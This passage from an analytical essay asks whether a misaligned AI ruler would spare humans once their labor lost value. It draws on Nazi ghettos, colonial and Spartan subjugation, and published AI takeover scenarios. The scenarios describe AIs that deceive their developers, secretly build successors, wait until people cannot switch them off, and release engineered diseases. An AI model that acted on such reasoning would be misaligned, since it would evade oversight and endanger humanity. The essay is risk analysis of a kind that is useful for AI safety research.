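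This strategy could not protect people unable to work. Between January and May 1942 the Germans took about 55,000 people from Łódź to Chełmno and murdered them. In September they demanded the sick, the old and children under ten. Rumkowski publicly begged parents to give up their children so that others might live, and the Germans took more than 15,000 people. After that, the ghetto was practically a labor camp. In the spring of 1943, 80,000 of its inmates were working for the German war economy, and the ghetto outlasted Warsaw's by more than a year.

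By the start of August 1944 the Soviet army had reached the Vistula, about 75 miles from Łódź, and halted there. That month the Germans deported more than 60,000 people from the ghetto to Auschwitz and murdered most of them, including Rumkowski. When Soviet troops entered Łódź in January 1945, they found fewer than 1,000 Jews alive in the ghetto.

Several thousand others survived the camps, and some people credit Rumkowski's policy for their survival. Marek Edelman, the last commander of the Warsaw ghetto uprising, called that view nonsense (Baranowski 2010). Isaiah Trunk studied hundreds of Jewish councils and found that all their strategies, chiefly bribery and labor, failed. If the Soviet army had kept advancing in August 1944, labor might have saved tens of thousands of people in Łódź. Work delayed the killing of those who could do it, by about two years in Łódź, but the delay could save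 them only if Germany was defeated in that time.

### Killing people whose work was needed

Some German officials asked whether useful workers were exempt. In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic states and part of Belarus, asked Berlin whether he was to kill all Jews regardless of economic interests, such as the army's need for skilled workers in arms factories. The Ministry for the Occupied Eastern Territories replied in December that economic considerations should in principle play no part. Despite this instruction, some Jewish workers were kept alive in the Vilna, Kaunas and Riga ghettos into 1943, and a few of them survived the war.

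Mędykowski (2018), in *Macht Arbeit Frei?*, divides forced labor in the General Government into two periods. Jews worked to eat until 1942, when the SS began deporting them from the ghettos to the killing centers. After that they worked to stay alive, and from autumn 1942 a job in the arms industry could save a life, at least for a time. Mędykowski argues that only the SS wanted every Jew dead, while other German organizations were opposed or neutral. That seems too generous to the other organizations. *The Development of Holocaust Research* notes broad agreement among historians that the army, civil administration and economic planners cooperated with the SS more than they fought it. But officials who were losing workers sometimes objected, as Frank did.

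Germany had plenty of work for people to do, and by 1944 it was employing 7.1 million foreign workers. That year it deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary to Auschwitz, where the SS selected a minority for labor and murdered most of the others on arrival. Browning concludes that the regime murdered the Jews mainly for ideological reasons, even though this meant killing large numbers of workers during a growing labor shortage.

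Soviet prisoners of war are a useful comparison because the Nazis despised them but had no plan to kill them all. Germany captured more than three million in 1941. Its army had deliberately neglected to prepare for their care, as Browning points out, and its economic planners intended to let millions of Soviet citizens starve. Hitler approved using the prisoners as workers on a large scale only at the end of October, when labor was running short. In February 1942 a German labor official complained that 3.9 million had been available and only 1.1 million were left. Conditions then improved somewhat for those who could work, though prisoners kept dying in large numbers. More than three million Soviet prisoners died in German hands during the war. The regime had treated them as worthless because it expected a quick victory, and most of them were dead by the time it realized it needed their labor.

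### The killings of November 1943

Jews were no military danger to Germany in 1939, but Hitler regarded them as a mortal threat, and Nazi leaders extended that idea to children. In October 1943 Himmler told party leaders that he had not felt entitled to kill Jewish adults and let their children grow up to take revenge.

By then Jews had revolted several times. Fighters in the Warsaw ghetto had held out for nearly a month from April 19. Prisoners rose at Treblinka on August 2, an underground group fought in the Białystok ghetto the same month, and prisoners rose at Sobibór on October 14. None of the revolts endangered German rule, but they showed that Jews who had lost hope of surviving through labor might turn on their guards.

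The SS was still holding tens of thousands of Jewish workers in camps in the Lublin district, including many it had moved there from Warsaw along with their workshops. Himmler ordered them killed. On November 3 and 4, 1943, in an operation the SS called Harvest Festival, SS men and police shot about 42,000 people at Majdanek, Trawniki, Poniatowa and smaller camps. Prisoners had dug the trenches used for the shootings, believing they were for protection against air raids. Many of the dead had been making uniforms and other goods for the German forces, and some had worked for a company the SS owned.

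The SS didn't kill all its Jewish workers once it began to fear revolts. In the neighboring Radom district, Jews who made ammunition in factory camps stayed alive until the summer of 1944, and the workshops in Łódź also kept going. Perhaps ammunition was harder to do without than uniforms. The prisoners in Lublin may also have looked more dangerous, because so many came from Warsaw and Sobibór was close by. Being useful did not save these 42,000 people once the man who controlled their camps regarded them as a risk.

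### Assurances of resettlement and work

German officials got much of the compliance they needed by lying about where people were going. When they began emptying the Warsaw ghetto in July 1942, they announced that its inhabitants were moving east and exempted people with certain jobs, so thousands spent the first days searching for work papers. Later the Germans offered bread and jam to anyone who reported for deportation voluntarily, a powerful inducement for starving people. At Treblinka the SS disguised the arrival area as an ordinary railway station, and guards there and at other killing centers told people that they were about to take a shower. In August 1944 Hans Biebow, the German manager of the Łódź ghetto, assured its workers that they were going to factories in Germany and should take their cooking pots.

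These stories were believable partly because Germany really had sent Jews to labor camps and needed workers. Past experience also misled people. The historian Raul Hilberg argued that European Jews had learned over centuries to survive persecution by complying and trying to soften it. Mommsen told Gordon and colleagues that Jews in eastern Europe expected to outlast the Germans as their ancestors had outlasted pogroms. Anyone who suspected the truth had to consider that the Germans punished whole communities for resistance. As long as some of the community might live, an attack on the guards could cause more deaths than it prevented.

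The regime told much the same story to its own citizens. In 1942 the Nazi Party's head office withdrew an instruction to prepare Germans for harsh measures against the Jews and replaced it with the line that the Jews were going east to work. Mommsen takes this as a sign that the regime's leaders expected open talk of mass murder to be unpopular.

### How far the comparison with an AI goes

An AI could also begin with improvised containment. Suppose it moved people away from its factories temporarily, expecting to have enough robots and proper settlements within a year. If the robots came late, it might be left running camps it had never planned for, full of hungry, sick and rebellious people. Killing them would then be one way to solve its supply and security problems, even if it had not set out to kill anyone. A highly capable AI should foresee a famine better than Uebelhoer's staff did.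 But the Nazi plans failed largely because the planners were overconfident about the next military campaign, and an AI could make the same kind of mistake about its next factory.

Mistreatment could also reduce people's usefulness faster than progress in robotics would suggest. An AI that judged people by what they produced while hungry and confined might conclude, as German officials did, that their labor wasn't worth the food. The Łódź ghetto also supports the earlier point that an AI could kill most people long before it could do without all of them. The treatment of Soviet prisoners is a reason not to rely on option value to protect people, since their captors had good reason to keep them alive but recognized it too late.

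The greatest difference between the two cases is the Nazis' hatred of the Jews. The Nazis wanted the Jews gone before they knew how to get rid of them, so when one plan failed they looked for another, and they never accepted leaving them in peace. An indifferent AI could leave people alone wherever they weren't in its way. The fate of the Jews is therefore strong evidence that being useful may not protect people from a ruler who wants them dead, but much weaker evidence about a ruler who wants nothing in particular from them.

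Two of Mommsen's causes might also be missing. Germany was fighting a world war in which food and labor were scarce, whereas an AI that had completed its takeover might face no enemy. A single AI would have no rival offices trying to outdo each other. Several AIs might compete in this way, as might the many subordinates of one AI that delegated its decisions, but only if harshness toward people won approval from whoever was in charge.

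In another respect the comparison may understate the danger, because Hitler had to consider what Germans would tolerate, while an AI with its own robots would have no public to placate. In August 1941, after church leaders and others protested, Hitler officially halted a program that had murdered more than 70,000 disabled people, although the killing continued in secret.

The dispute over Hitler's mood in 1941 bears on whether people would be safer under a stronger AI. If Browning is right, the regime became most murderous when it felt surest of winning, because success freed Hitler to do something he already wanted to do. A stronger AI would need a smaller share of its resources to keep people alive, but it would also be freer to do what it wanted. Its strength would therefore make people safer only if it had no wish to harm them and made some effort not to ruin their environment. If Gerlach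 is right, American entry into the war removed one of the last reasons for keeping Jews alive. An AI might similarly lose its reason to spare people it had been keeping as bargaining chips.

The killing ended because Allied armies destroyed the regime. Jews who stayed alive through labor had some chance of surviving until then, and those in Łódź came within months of liberation. After a complete AI takeover, humans would have no outside army to wait for unless a rival AI took that role.

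## Testing the reasoning against other subjugated populations

Nazi Germany was chosen as a case because it ended in extermination, so it can't show how often subjugation leads to extermination. A fair estimate would require a list of every population that fell completely under someone else's power, and a count of how many the rulers wiped out. Nobody has such a list. Suppose it had 100 populations, and five were exterminated. A historian who studied only those five would find fear, hunger and failed deportations in most of them, and might never learn that many of the other 95 had suffered the same things and survived.

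Surviving records probably overstate how often subjugated peoples survive. Serfs, slaves and colonial subjects mostly survived as peoples, often after terrible losses, and their descendants can tell what happened to them, while a small people that died out completely has no descendants to do so. But subjugation has clearly lasted for generations in many places, which raises the question of what the rulers who turned to killing had in common.

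### Colonizers who wanted labor and colonizers who wanted land

Patrick Wolfe, who helped found settler colonial studies, distinguishes colonizers who wanted to exploit people's labor from those who wanted land and saw the people living on it as in the way. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) calls the second pattern a logic of elimination. It has sometimes led to genocide but isn't the same thing, because settlers could also get rid of a people by expelling them or absorbing them into settler society.

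The Dutch in Java wanted labor, and from 1830 they made villages grow coffee, sugar and indigo for export. These demands contributed to deadly famines in the 1840s, but the Dutch had no reason to want the Javanese gone. By 1900 about 28 million people lived on the island, several times as many as a century earlier.

British settlers in Tasmania wanted grazing land for their sheep, and convicts shipped from Britain did much of the work. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island when the British arrived in 1803. Disease and war with the settlers killed nearly all of them within about thirty years. The colonial government moved about 200 survivors to a smaller island, where most of them died. Tasmania still has an Aboriginal community, descended partly from women who had children with sealers.

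An AI that took power early would start out like the Dutch and become more like the Tasmanian settlers. It would need human workers at first. Later, robots would do the work, as convicts did in Tasmania, and the AI might still want the land people live on for solar panels.

Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, gathers historians' criticisms of Wolfe's contrast. Settlers often used Indigenous labor as well as taking land, and colonizers who wanted labor sometimes killed enormous numbers of people. The Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium owned from 1885 to 1908, forced people to work with such violence that several hundred thousand, and perhaps millions, died.

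Another of Schayegh's examples is German South West Africa, now Namibia, where German forces committed genocide against the Herero, Nama and San between 1904 and 1908. Theodor Leutwein, the governor, had objected to exterminating the Herero because the colony needed them as herders and laborers. Lothar von Trotha, the general who took over the campaign, ordered their extermination anyway. As in the ghettos, the victims' usefulness as workers did little to protect them once the people in charge of the killing had other priorities.

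The criticism that matters most for estimating probabilities is that Wolfe's theory leaves out cases where settlers failed to replace the existing population. Scholars who follow Wolfe generally count a place as a settler colony only if the settlers became the majority and gained independence. Wolfe therefore classed South Africa as a colony with settlers, not a settler colony. The definition also excludes French Algeria and Portuguese Angola, where settlers took land but the Indigenous majority eventually won. Leaving out these cases makes the desire for land look more reliably destructive than it was. Including them wouldn't make it look harmless, since the French conquest of Algeria after 1830 killed a large part of the population.

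Wolfe also wrote that "invasion is a structure not an event". Schayegh replies that this leaves out how single events can change a structure. In August 1955, during Algeria's war of independence, workers at a mine near Philippeville killed 37 Europeans, ten of them children, whom they had known for years. French soldiers and settler militias killed thousands of Muslims in revenge. A constant yearly chance of mass killing would poorly describe Algeria, where 132 years of colonial rule included long quiet periods and sudden massacres. It might describe the rule of an AI that faced a revolt just as poorly.

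### When mass killing pays

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, model a related idea in economic terms. In the model, a country earns income from people's work and from natural resources such as oil, and the group in power has to share the resource income with a rival group. Killing some of the rivals leaves fewer people to claim a share, but the country also loses what the dead would have produced.

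A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how the two effects compare. Let the ruling group have $N_r$ members and the rival group $N_o$. They divide oil income $R$ by headcount, and the rulers collect $\tau$ in tax from each rival. The rulers then receive

$$R\,\frac{N_r}{N_r+N_o} + \tau N_o.$$

Suppose each group has 5 million members and the oil brings in $10 billion a year. Killing a million rivals would raise the rulers' share from a half to five-ninths, which is worth about $556 million a year. If each victim had paid $300 a year in tax, the rulers would lose $300 million of revenue and still gain about $256 million a year overall.

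| Oil income | Tax per rival | Extra oil income | Lost tax | Rulers' yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $300 | $556 million | $300 million | $256 million |
| $10 billion | $1,000 | $556 million | $1 billion | −$444 million |
| $2 billion | $300 | $111 million | $300 million | −$189 million |

Killing benefits the rulers only in the top row, where there is a lot of oil and people's work is worth little. The full model predicts that mass killings are most likely under those two conditions, and also when a society is polarized and when institutions limit how unequally the rulers can divide resource income. Such limits raise the risk because rulers who must share oil money by headcount can increase their part by killing some of the people entitled to a share. Rulers who can keep all the money don't have this incentive.

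Esteban and colleagues tested the predictions by comparing countries and then ethnic groups. Both comparisons supported the link between mass killing and resources such as oil, gas and diamonds. Countries with oil differ from others in many ways, including how badly their governments behave, so the results for ethnic groups are a valuable check. They also fit Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's finding that oil income helps leaders survive unrest, though that study didn't look at killing.

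The rulers in the model kill people who can claim part of the income. Completely disempowered people can't claim anything, so an AI would save only their upkeep by killing them. An AI with good robots therefore may not belong in the top row, even though its income would come from machines and sunlight and people's work would add almost nothing. The model is more worrying for an incomplete takeover, or for a surrender bargain that left people a quarter of the world's resources, because the AI could then gain that quarter by killing them.

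### The helots of Sparta

The helots, who farmed Sparta's land, are probably the best-known example of a population that its rulers both needed and feared. Sparta ruled the helots of neighboring Messenia for roughly three centuries, until about 369 BC, and those of its home region, Laconia, for even longer.

Spartan citizens could not have lived as they did without helots. They lived in the city and spent most of their time on military and civic duties. According to Hodkinson's *Spartiates, helots and the direction of the agrarian economy*, helots probably handed over a share of each harvest. Every citizen had to contribute barley flour, wine, cheese and figs to a common mess each month, and lost his citizenship if he couldn't.

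Nobody knows how many helots there were. In *Helot Numbers*, Scheidel estimates that the land could have fed between about 69,000 and 219,000 helots in the early fifth century BC, depending on crop yields, the area farmed and how much people ate. There were about 30,000 Spartans at the time, including women and children, so this is between two and seven helots for every Spartan. Scheidel treats these figures as probable maximums.

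The helots could be dangerous. After an earthquake in 464 BC they revolted and, according to *Plutarch's Lives* (1914 translation), put Sparta in the greatest peril. Thucydides wrote in the *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1919 translation) that guarding against the helots had shaped most Spartan policy. He also wrote that the Spartans invited the helots who thought they had served best in war to come forward, supposedly to be freed. The Spartans reasoned that the men who claimed freedom first would be the most likely to rebel. About 2,000 of those chosen put on crowns and went round the temples, and soon afterwards the Spartans secretly killed them.

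Thucydides gives no date for these murders, and their secrecy makes the story hard to check. If it is true, the victims were between 4 and 11 percent of able-bodied helot men by Scheidel's estimates, and at most about 3 percent of all helots. The Spartans could have removed many likely rebels while losing little of the harvest.

Sparta also had an institution called the krypteia. In Plutarch's account, young men armed with daggers hid by day and killed helots on the roads at night, and sometimes went into the fields to kill the strongest. Plutarch cites Aristotle for the claim that Sparta's magistrates declared war on the helots each year so that killing them would not be impious. But Plutarch lived some five centuries after the revolt, and thought that such cruelty began only after it. Bad Ancient's *Was the Krypteia Sparta's Secret Police?* points out that Plato describes the krypteia as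 something more like endurance training. Modern historians still argue about how harshly the Spartans treated the helots. Paul Cartledge, relying mainly on Thucydides and Aristotle, concludes that the Spartans were brutal (summarized in Bryn Mawr Classical Review, 2005).

Sparta put a great deal of effort into containing the helots and still lost workers who fled. According to Livius, a website on ancient history, the Spartans kept strict military discipline because they needed to be permanently on guard. *Conquerors and Serfs*, by the historian Hans van Wees, argues that many Messenians went abroad whenever Sparta crushed a revolt, and that the Spartans must have replaced them with other slaves or dependent workers.

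The Spartans also offered rewards. In 424 BC they sent 700 helots to fight in northern Greece, partly to keep them away from Messenia while an enemy force held a base there. Other helots later volunteered to fight in return for a promise of freedom, despite what had happened to the 2,000.

Sparta lost Messenia because a foreign army, from Thebes, defeated it at Leuctra in 371 BC. According to Kennell's *Agreste genus*, Sparta lost a third of its territory and most of its helots after the defeat. The helots of Laconia also rebelled, but they remained under Spartan control for centuries more.

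The example of the helots supports the idea that a ruler will tolerate a dangerous population it can't replace. An AI might behave like the Spartans, killing engineers who looked capable of building a rival and keeping the rest at work. But Sparta needed most of its helots in every generation, since no other source of food could support so many citizens. An AI building robots would need fewer people each year, so the example is much less reassuring about later years.

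### Freed slaves and the cotton-picking machine

American slaveholders had a financial reason to keep enslaved people alive, because they could sell them. By the end of 1865, emancipation had removed that reason for about 4 million people. White Southerners then killed many of them, in massacres such as those at Memphis in 1866 and Colfax, Louisiana, in 1873, and in thousands of later lynchings. But the country's Black population doubled, from 4.4 million in 1860 to 8.8 million in 1900.

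Federal troops and new constitutional rights gave freed people some protection at first. In 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to defend Republican governments in the South, and over the next three decades Southern states took the vote away from most Black men. The Black population kept growing, so something else must have been restraining the killing. The most likely explanation is that planters needed freed people's labor as much as ever, even though they no longer owned them. By 1880 the South was growing more cotton than before the war, and some states passed laws to hinder recruiters who tried to hire workers away.

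Southern states also rented out convicts, most of them Black, to mines, railroads and plantations. A company whose prisoner died could rent another, and in the worst years more than a tenth of the prisoners in some states died. The companies needed labor, but they had little reason to keep any particular worker alive. People working under an AI that could train anyone through an earpiece might be in a similar position.

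The mechanization of cotton picking is therefore a better example of people losing their economic use than emancipation is. Machines harvested less than a tenth of the American crop in 1950 and almost all of it by 1970, leaving planters with little need for the Black families who had picked cotton by hand. Millions of Black Southerners moved to cities in the North and West between 1940 and 1970, some because machines had replaced them and many because factories were hiring.

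Those who stayed could depend for food on officials who wanted nothing from them. In 1962 Leflore County, Mississippi, stopped distributing free federal food to some 20,000 people, mostly poor Black farm workers, after activists began registering Black voters there. Supporters elsewhere in the country sent food, and the county resumed distribution the following spring under pressure from the federal government.

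After their labor lost its value, these people were protected because they could leave, a stronger government could overrule the local one, and they were citizens whose treatment was becoming a national political issue. A complete AI takeover would remove all these protections, unless another AI offered people somewhere to go.

### Working horses after the engine

Soares's comparison of people to horses is closer to an AI takeover in one respect, because horses and their owners were different species. Horses were also harmless, so farmers had no security reason to get rid of them. The number of horses and mules on American farms still fell from about 26 million around 1918 to 14 million in 1940, slightly under 8 million in 1950 and 3 million in 1960.

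This fall of almost 90 percent didn't require a slaughter. Suppose horses live for 18 years and a herd has equal numbers of every age. Then about 5.6 percent die each year. The number of horses and mules fell by nearly 3 percent a year until 1940, which would happen if farmers bred about half as many foals as they needed to replace the dead. If farmers stopped breeding altogether, the herd would shrink by 56 percent in ten years, slightly less than the actual fall of about 60 percent in the 1950s.

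Many unwanted horses died early because their owners sold them for pet food, leather and glue. The arithmetic can't separate those deaths from natural ones, but it supports the view that the horse population declined largely because people bred fewer of them.

Around the First World War, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules, and farmers who bought tractors could use that land to grow crops to sell. The country's horse population later recovered to several million, mostly because people liked riding. This partly supports Christiano's view that a mild preference can protect a useless population, although the preference did much more to preserve the species than to maintain its numbers.

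People, unlike horses, decide for themselves whether to have children, so a human population would not dwindle just because an AI had no use for it.

### What human rulers had that an AI might lack

Human rulers need the same air, water and climate as the people they rule. A conqueror who boiled the oceans to expand his industry would have died too, so history has no precedent for the side effect that Greenblatt and Soares worry about. Belonging to the same species may also make sympathy easier, though it gave the helots little protection.

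Human rulers also depended on human labor. Tasmania's settlers could do without Aboriginal workers, but not without convicts, soldiers and shepherds. Such people can refuse orders or change sides, and some object to killing, whereas robots that obeyed an AI perfectly would do none of these things.

Outside opinion restrained some rulers. Evangelicals and opponents of slavery in Britain pressed for better treatment of Aboriginal Australians in the 1830s and 1840s, but this came too late to help most of the Tasmanians. The German government made Trotha withdraw his extermination order after about two months, although thousands of prisoners then died in camps. Schayegh recommends a model of French Algeria that includes not only the settlers and the people they ruled but also public opinion in France and the international situation. But outsiders need a reason to intervene, and the United States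 put no pressure on Portugal's settler colonies in Africa because Portugal was a useful ally.

An AI might also lack some of the motives that led human rulers to kill, such as racial hatred or a desire for revenge. Colonial labor systems and the helots are reasonable comparisons for the years when it still needed workers, and they suggest that most people would live, though possibly in very harsh conditions. The closest precedents for the years afterwards are the cotton pickers, whom powerful outsiders protected, and the horses, whose numbers fell by nearly 90 percent although no one wished them harm.

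## Reading published takeover scenarios for when people die and why

Every human ruler has needed some human labor, so history has no example of what happens when a ruler can do without it. Several AI researchers have written stories that cover the period after an AI ruler stops needing human labor. Most end with nearly everyone dead, but they differ widely on when people die and why.

Readers can compare the stories by when people lose control, when the AI stops needing them, when and why the killing happens, and who is left. The gaps between the dates are more useful than the dates themselves, because a story can be years wrong about when AI becomes powerful and still be right about what a powerful AI would do next.

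### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) has two endings. In the one its authors found most plausible, an American company's best AI shows signs of disloyalty, but the company keeps racing a Chinese rival. The AI secretly builds a successor to serve its own interests. *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The chapter for 2030 is titled "Takeover", but by then people have held power only in name for about two years.

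The AI could attempt an open coup in December 2027 but holds back because people could probably still switch it off. In 2028 it runs special economic zones, where it uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to tell human workers how to build each factory. By the end of that year the zones are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, agree to be replaced by a single successor. By late 2029 people are obsolete in all but a few niche industries, and most live on a luxurious basic income. They know the AI could overpower them, but they trust it more with each peaceful week.

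The AI still waits, because it cares a great deal about succeeding and its chances improve as it gains power. In AXRP episode 50 (2026), Lifland said that the AIs are "not in a rush". They first want to be almost certain that they could survive without people.

By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months it expands around the places where people live. Then the AI decides people are too much of an impediment, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the rest. This happens about two and a half years after people lose control and six to nine months after they stop being useful.

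The date when people become obsolete in the story fits its robot numbers. If production was a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubled each year, the zones would have made another 20 million by early 2030, roughly enough to replace the people who keep today's AIs running. But a million a month is 12 million a year, which is more than Denain and Rivière thought plausible even for 2030.

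The reason for the killing is less convincing. By 2030 people are neither useful nor dangerous, and the AI could move them out of its way. If Greenblatt is right that sparing people would delay an AI by less than a month, only an AI with practically no concern for them, or one in a great hurry, would kill them for their land. The scenario's AI does have goals of this kind. Its only aim is to make the world safe for its predecessor by gathering resources and removing possible threats. Lifland recalled giving this type of goal a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

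He still thinks many paths would lead to the outcome once everyone defers to misaligned AIs. Kokotajlo similarly told Rodriguez that he expects extinction by default because a superintelligent AI could pursue its goals better without people. That may be true, but whether it would kill them depends on how much better it could do without them and whether it has other goals.

In the story, robots scan the victims' brains for study or possible revival, so the AI keeps some of the option value of living people. Later, the Earth has bioengineered humanlike creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything the AI does.

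### Clymer's story

In *AI 2027*, people die after they have become useless. Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* puts most of the deaths before people become useless. His AI, U3, secretly gains control of its developer's data centers in March 2026. Its competitors, some of them loyal to their human makers, are getting stronger every day, so U3 can't wait for governments to hand over their armies.

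In mid-2026, U3 tricks the United States and China into a war and then releases engineered diseases. (The story's dates conflict, since the war begins in July and the diseases follow two weeks later, in June.) People outnumber robots a million to one that summer, so U3 still needs human workers. It has already vaccinated or equipped members of criminal groups and cults, who work in its hidden bases under constant surveillance.

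When a fifth of humanity is dead, U3 offers governments vaccines and disease-resistant crops in return for surrender. Russia tests the samples and accepts, although the tests show only that U3 has what it is offering, not that it will keep its word. The United States and China, still fighting U3, ignore the offer and fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities because Russia has surrendered.

By January 2027 only 3 percent of people, about 250 million, are alive. U3's human soldiers collect survivors, industry recovers, and by 2031 robots outnumber human laborers. U3 no longer needs people and could kill the rest. But it has kept "a grain of morality", so it builds glass domes to protect them from the contaminated biosphere and the rising heat.

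Because of that grain of morality, U3 spares the people still alive in 2031, but it didn't spare the other 8 billion when it was afraid of losing to its competitors. The story fits both Greenblatt's view that an AI might kill many people while taking over and Christiano's view that an AI whose power is secure would need very little concern for people to spare them. A forecast that counts only extinction would put this story in the same category as a takeover in which nobody died.

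Clymer says the story is not a prediction and that he doesn't expect AI to progress so fast. For the question of when people die, 2031 is the story's weakest date, because robots could outnumber human workers and still depend on them for repairs. U3 might therefore need people for several more years.

### Sable

According to SuperSummary's guide to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book's AI, Sable, escapes from its developer but can't safely make itself much smarter, because retraining might change its goals. It spends its first months gathering money, computers and human helpers. Its main worry is that someone will build a competitor, and it can't reach some military laboratories.

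Sable therefore starts an epidemic that weakens human control. It still needs people to maintain the technology it runs on, and it can choose whom to save because its copies design each patient's treatment. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. Factories start making humanoid robots, whose numbers grow as the deaths continue.

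This arrangement ends three years after Sable left the laboratory, when Sable comes to understand its own workings well enough to improve itself without changing what it wants. It quickly becomes superintelligent. After about a week of experiments it has molecular machines, and soon it has factories that may double in number every hour. At that rate, with enough energy and materials, one gram of them would become a billion tons in just over two days. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would probably then kill people deliberately. If it didn't, people would die when it boiled the oceans to cool its reactors, covered the fields with solar collectors or blocked out the sun.

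Sable keeps people for their labor for roughly three years, using fewer each year. Robots reduce its need for people, but the breakthrough in self-understanding ends it. If the breakthrough had taken ten years, some people might have survived until ordinary robots could run everything. The story combines gradual replacement with a sudden end that someone watching only the robot factories would not predict.

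### Shorter scenarios

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control to AI, without giving dates for either. In one, AIs pursue measurable targets such as reported profits or approval ratings, and people gradually lose the ability to steer toward what they really want. In the other, AIs that seek influence cooperate until a crisis lets them stop, and so many automated systems fail at once that people can't recover. Christiano says much more about how people lose power than about what happens to them afterwards.

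In Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), AI-run companies trade mainly with one another, and their factories become too well defended and too closely tied to people's basic needs for anyone to stop them. No AI sets out to kill anyone, but the companies gradually use up or ruin the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't, until people can no longer survive.

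*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts possible disasters by who, if anyone, intends the killing. In the scenario where no one does, robots win legal rights, take nearly all the jobs in 2030 and come to outnumber human voters. Land then earns more from solar panels than from crops. People protest, but they have no money or votes to back their demands, and most starve within a few years after the world gives up farming.

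In the taxonomy's case of deliberate killing by AI, the AIs win a world war with the help of human allies. They keep the survivors entertained, and many survivors fall in love with AIs whose job is to placate them. Meanwhile, the AIs secretly build a robot economy that can run by itself. Once it is ready, they harvest the biosphere, including people, for fuel and building materials. This is the purest example of the stage view. But people contain only about 0.01 percent of the carbon in living things, so an AI could spare their bodies and lose almost nothing. It would have to give up far more material to protect the farms and forests people depend on.

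Two scenarios from 2026 have no complete takeover. Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in January, involves two misaligned AIs and a third loyal to people. The misaligned pair have secretly built weapons of mass destruction. Veld told readers on the project's blog that the pair would attack at once if they couldn't get a deal. But they would probably lose, so they prefer an agreement that gives them a share of the world's resources.

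The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a course of action rather than predicting what will happen. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and use the time to make it safe. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s. If the safety work failed and an AI took over in 2040, it would have little need for human labor.

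The table covers the scenarios in which people lose control.

| Scenario | Control lost | People no longer needed | When people die | Reason | Who is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | December 2027 | Late 2029 | Mid-2030 | They obstruct expansion | Nobody, only brain scans |
| Clymer | During 2026 | 2031 | Mid-2026 to January 2027 | The AI must beat its rivals | 3 percent, later in domes |
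| Sable | No exact date, probably within a year or so of its escape | About 3 years after its escape | 10 percent in the first epidemic, everyone after year 3 | Rivals at first, then resources | Nobody |
| Christiano, 2019 | Gradually, or in a crisis | No date | Not described in detail | Not described in detail | Unclear |
| Critch, 2021 | Gradually | No date | Gradually, after control is lost | Side effect of production | Nobody |
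| Critch and Tsimerman, unintended | Around 2030 | Around 2030 | Within a few years of farming ending | Machines need the land | Few or none |
| Critch and Tsimerman, deliberate | In a world war | When robots can run the economy | Many in the war, the rest once robots are ready | The AIs want materials | Nobody |

### The assumptions behind the dates

In *AI 2027* the AI waits for robots before killing people, so slower robot production would give people more time. If production only doubled each year from its 2026 level, the world would not have 20 million robots until the mid-2030s, and a patient AI would presumably wait until then.

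In Clymer's story, U3 kills most people mainly because it has rivals. Without them, it could have waited for its robots, as the AI in *AI 2027* does, and once it was secure, its grain of morality might have led it to spare everyone. An AI with the same values could thus kill 97 percent of humanity or nobody, depending on whether it had rivals. If U3 took the place of the AI in *AI 2027* in mid-2030, it would probably put people in domes when it wanted their land.

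Rival AIs can also prevent killing. Veld's misaligned AIs bargain because a strong, loyal AI would probably defeat them. U3 also faces several loyal AIs, but it expects to win if it strikes first and thinks they could catch up if it waits. An AI's decision to bargain or attack depends on whether it thinks its chances are getting better or worse.

The AI in *AI 2027* and Sable are both patient while they depend on people, but this only delays the deaths. Among the AIs in the table that kill deliberately, only U3 has any stated concern for people, and its story is the only one where a human population clearly survives. This pattern fits the argument that slight concern could determine whether people survive once an AI is secure, but it is hardly independent support, since Clymer wrote that concern into the plot.

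### How the AI 2027 authors have changed their dates

*AI 2027* treats 2027 as the single most likely year for AI to match people at all mental work, but its writers' median dates were somewhat later. They now publish regular forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI coding had improved faster than expected. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

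The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts slightly earlier again. It estimated that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 percent of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they would be too early if governments slowed it.

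The same adjustment gives a rough new date for the killing. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, about five and a quarter years before the deaths it describes. At 90 percent of the original pace, the deaths would come in early 2031, and at 70 percent, in late 2032. This calculation assumes that every part of the story slows equally, which is doubtful. The group's comparison covers measures such as how much AI speeds up software research, whereas the date of the killing depends largely on how fast robots can build factories.

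### Why a vivid story is not evidence of likelihood

A story becomes easier to imagine as its author adds details, but every detail also makes it less likely to come true exactly. If a story needs $n$ independent things to happen, with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, its probability is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

Ten details with a 70 percent chance each give a story with less than a 3 percent chance of being right in every respect.

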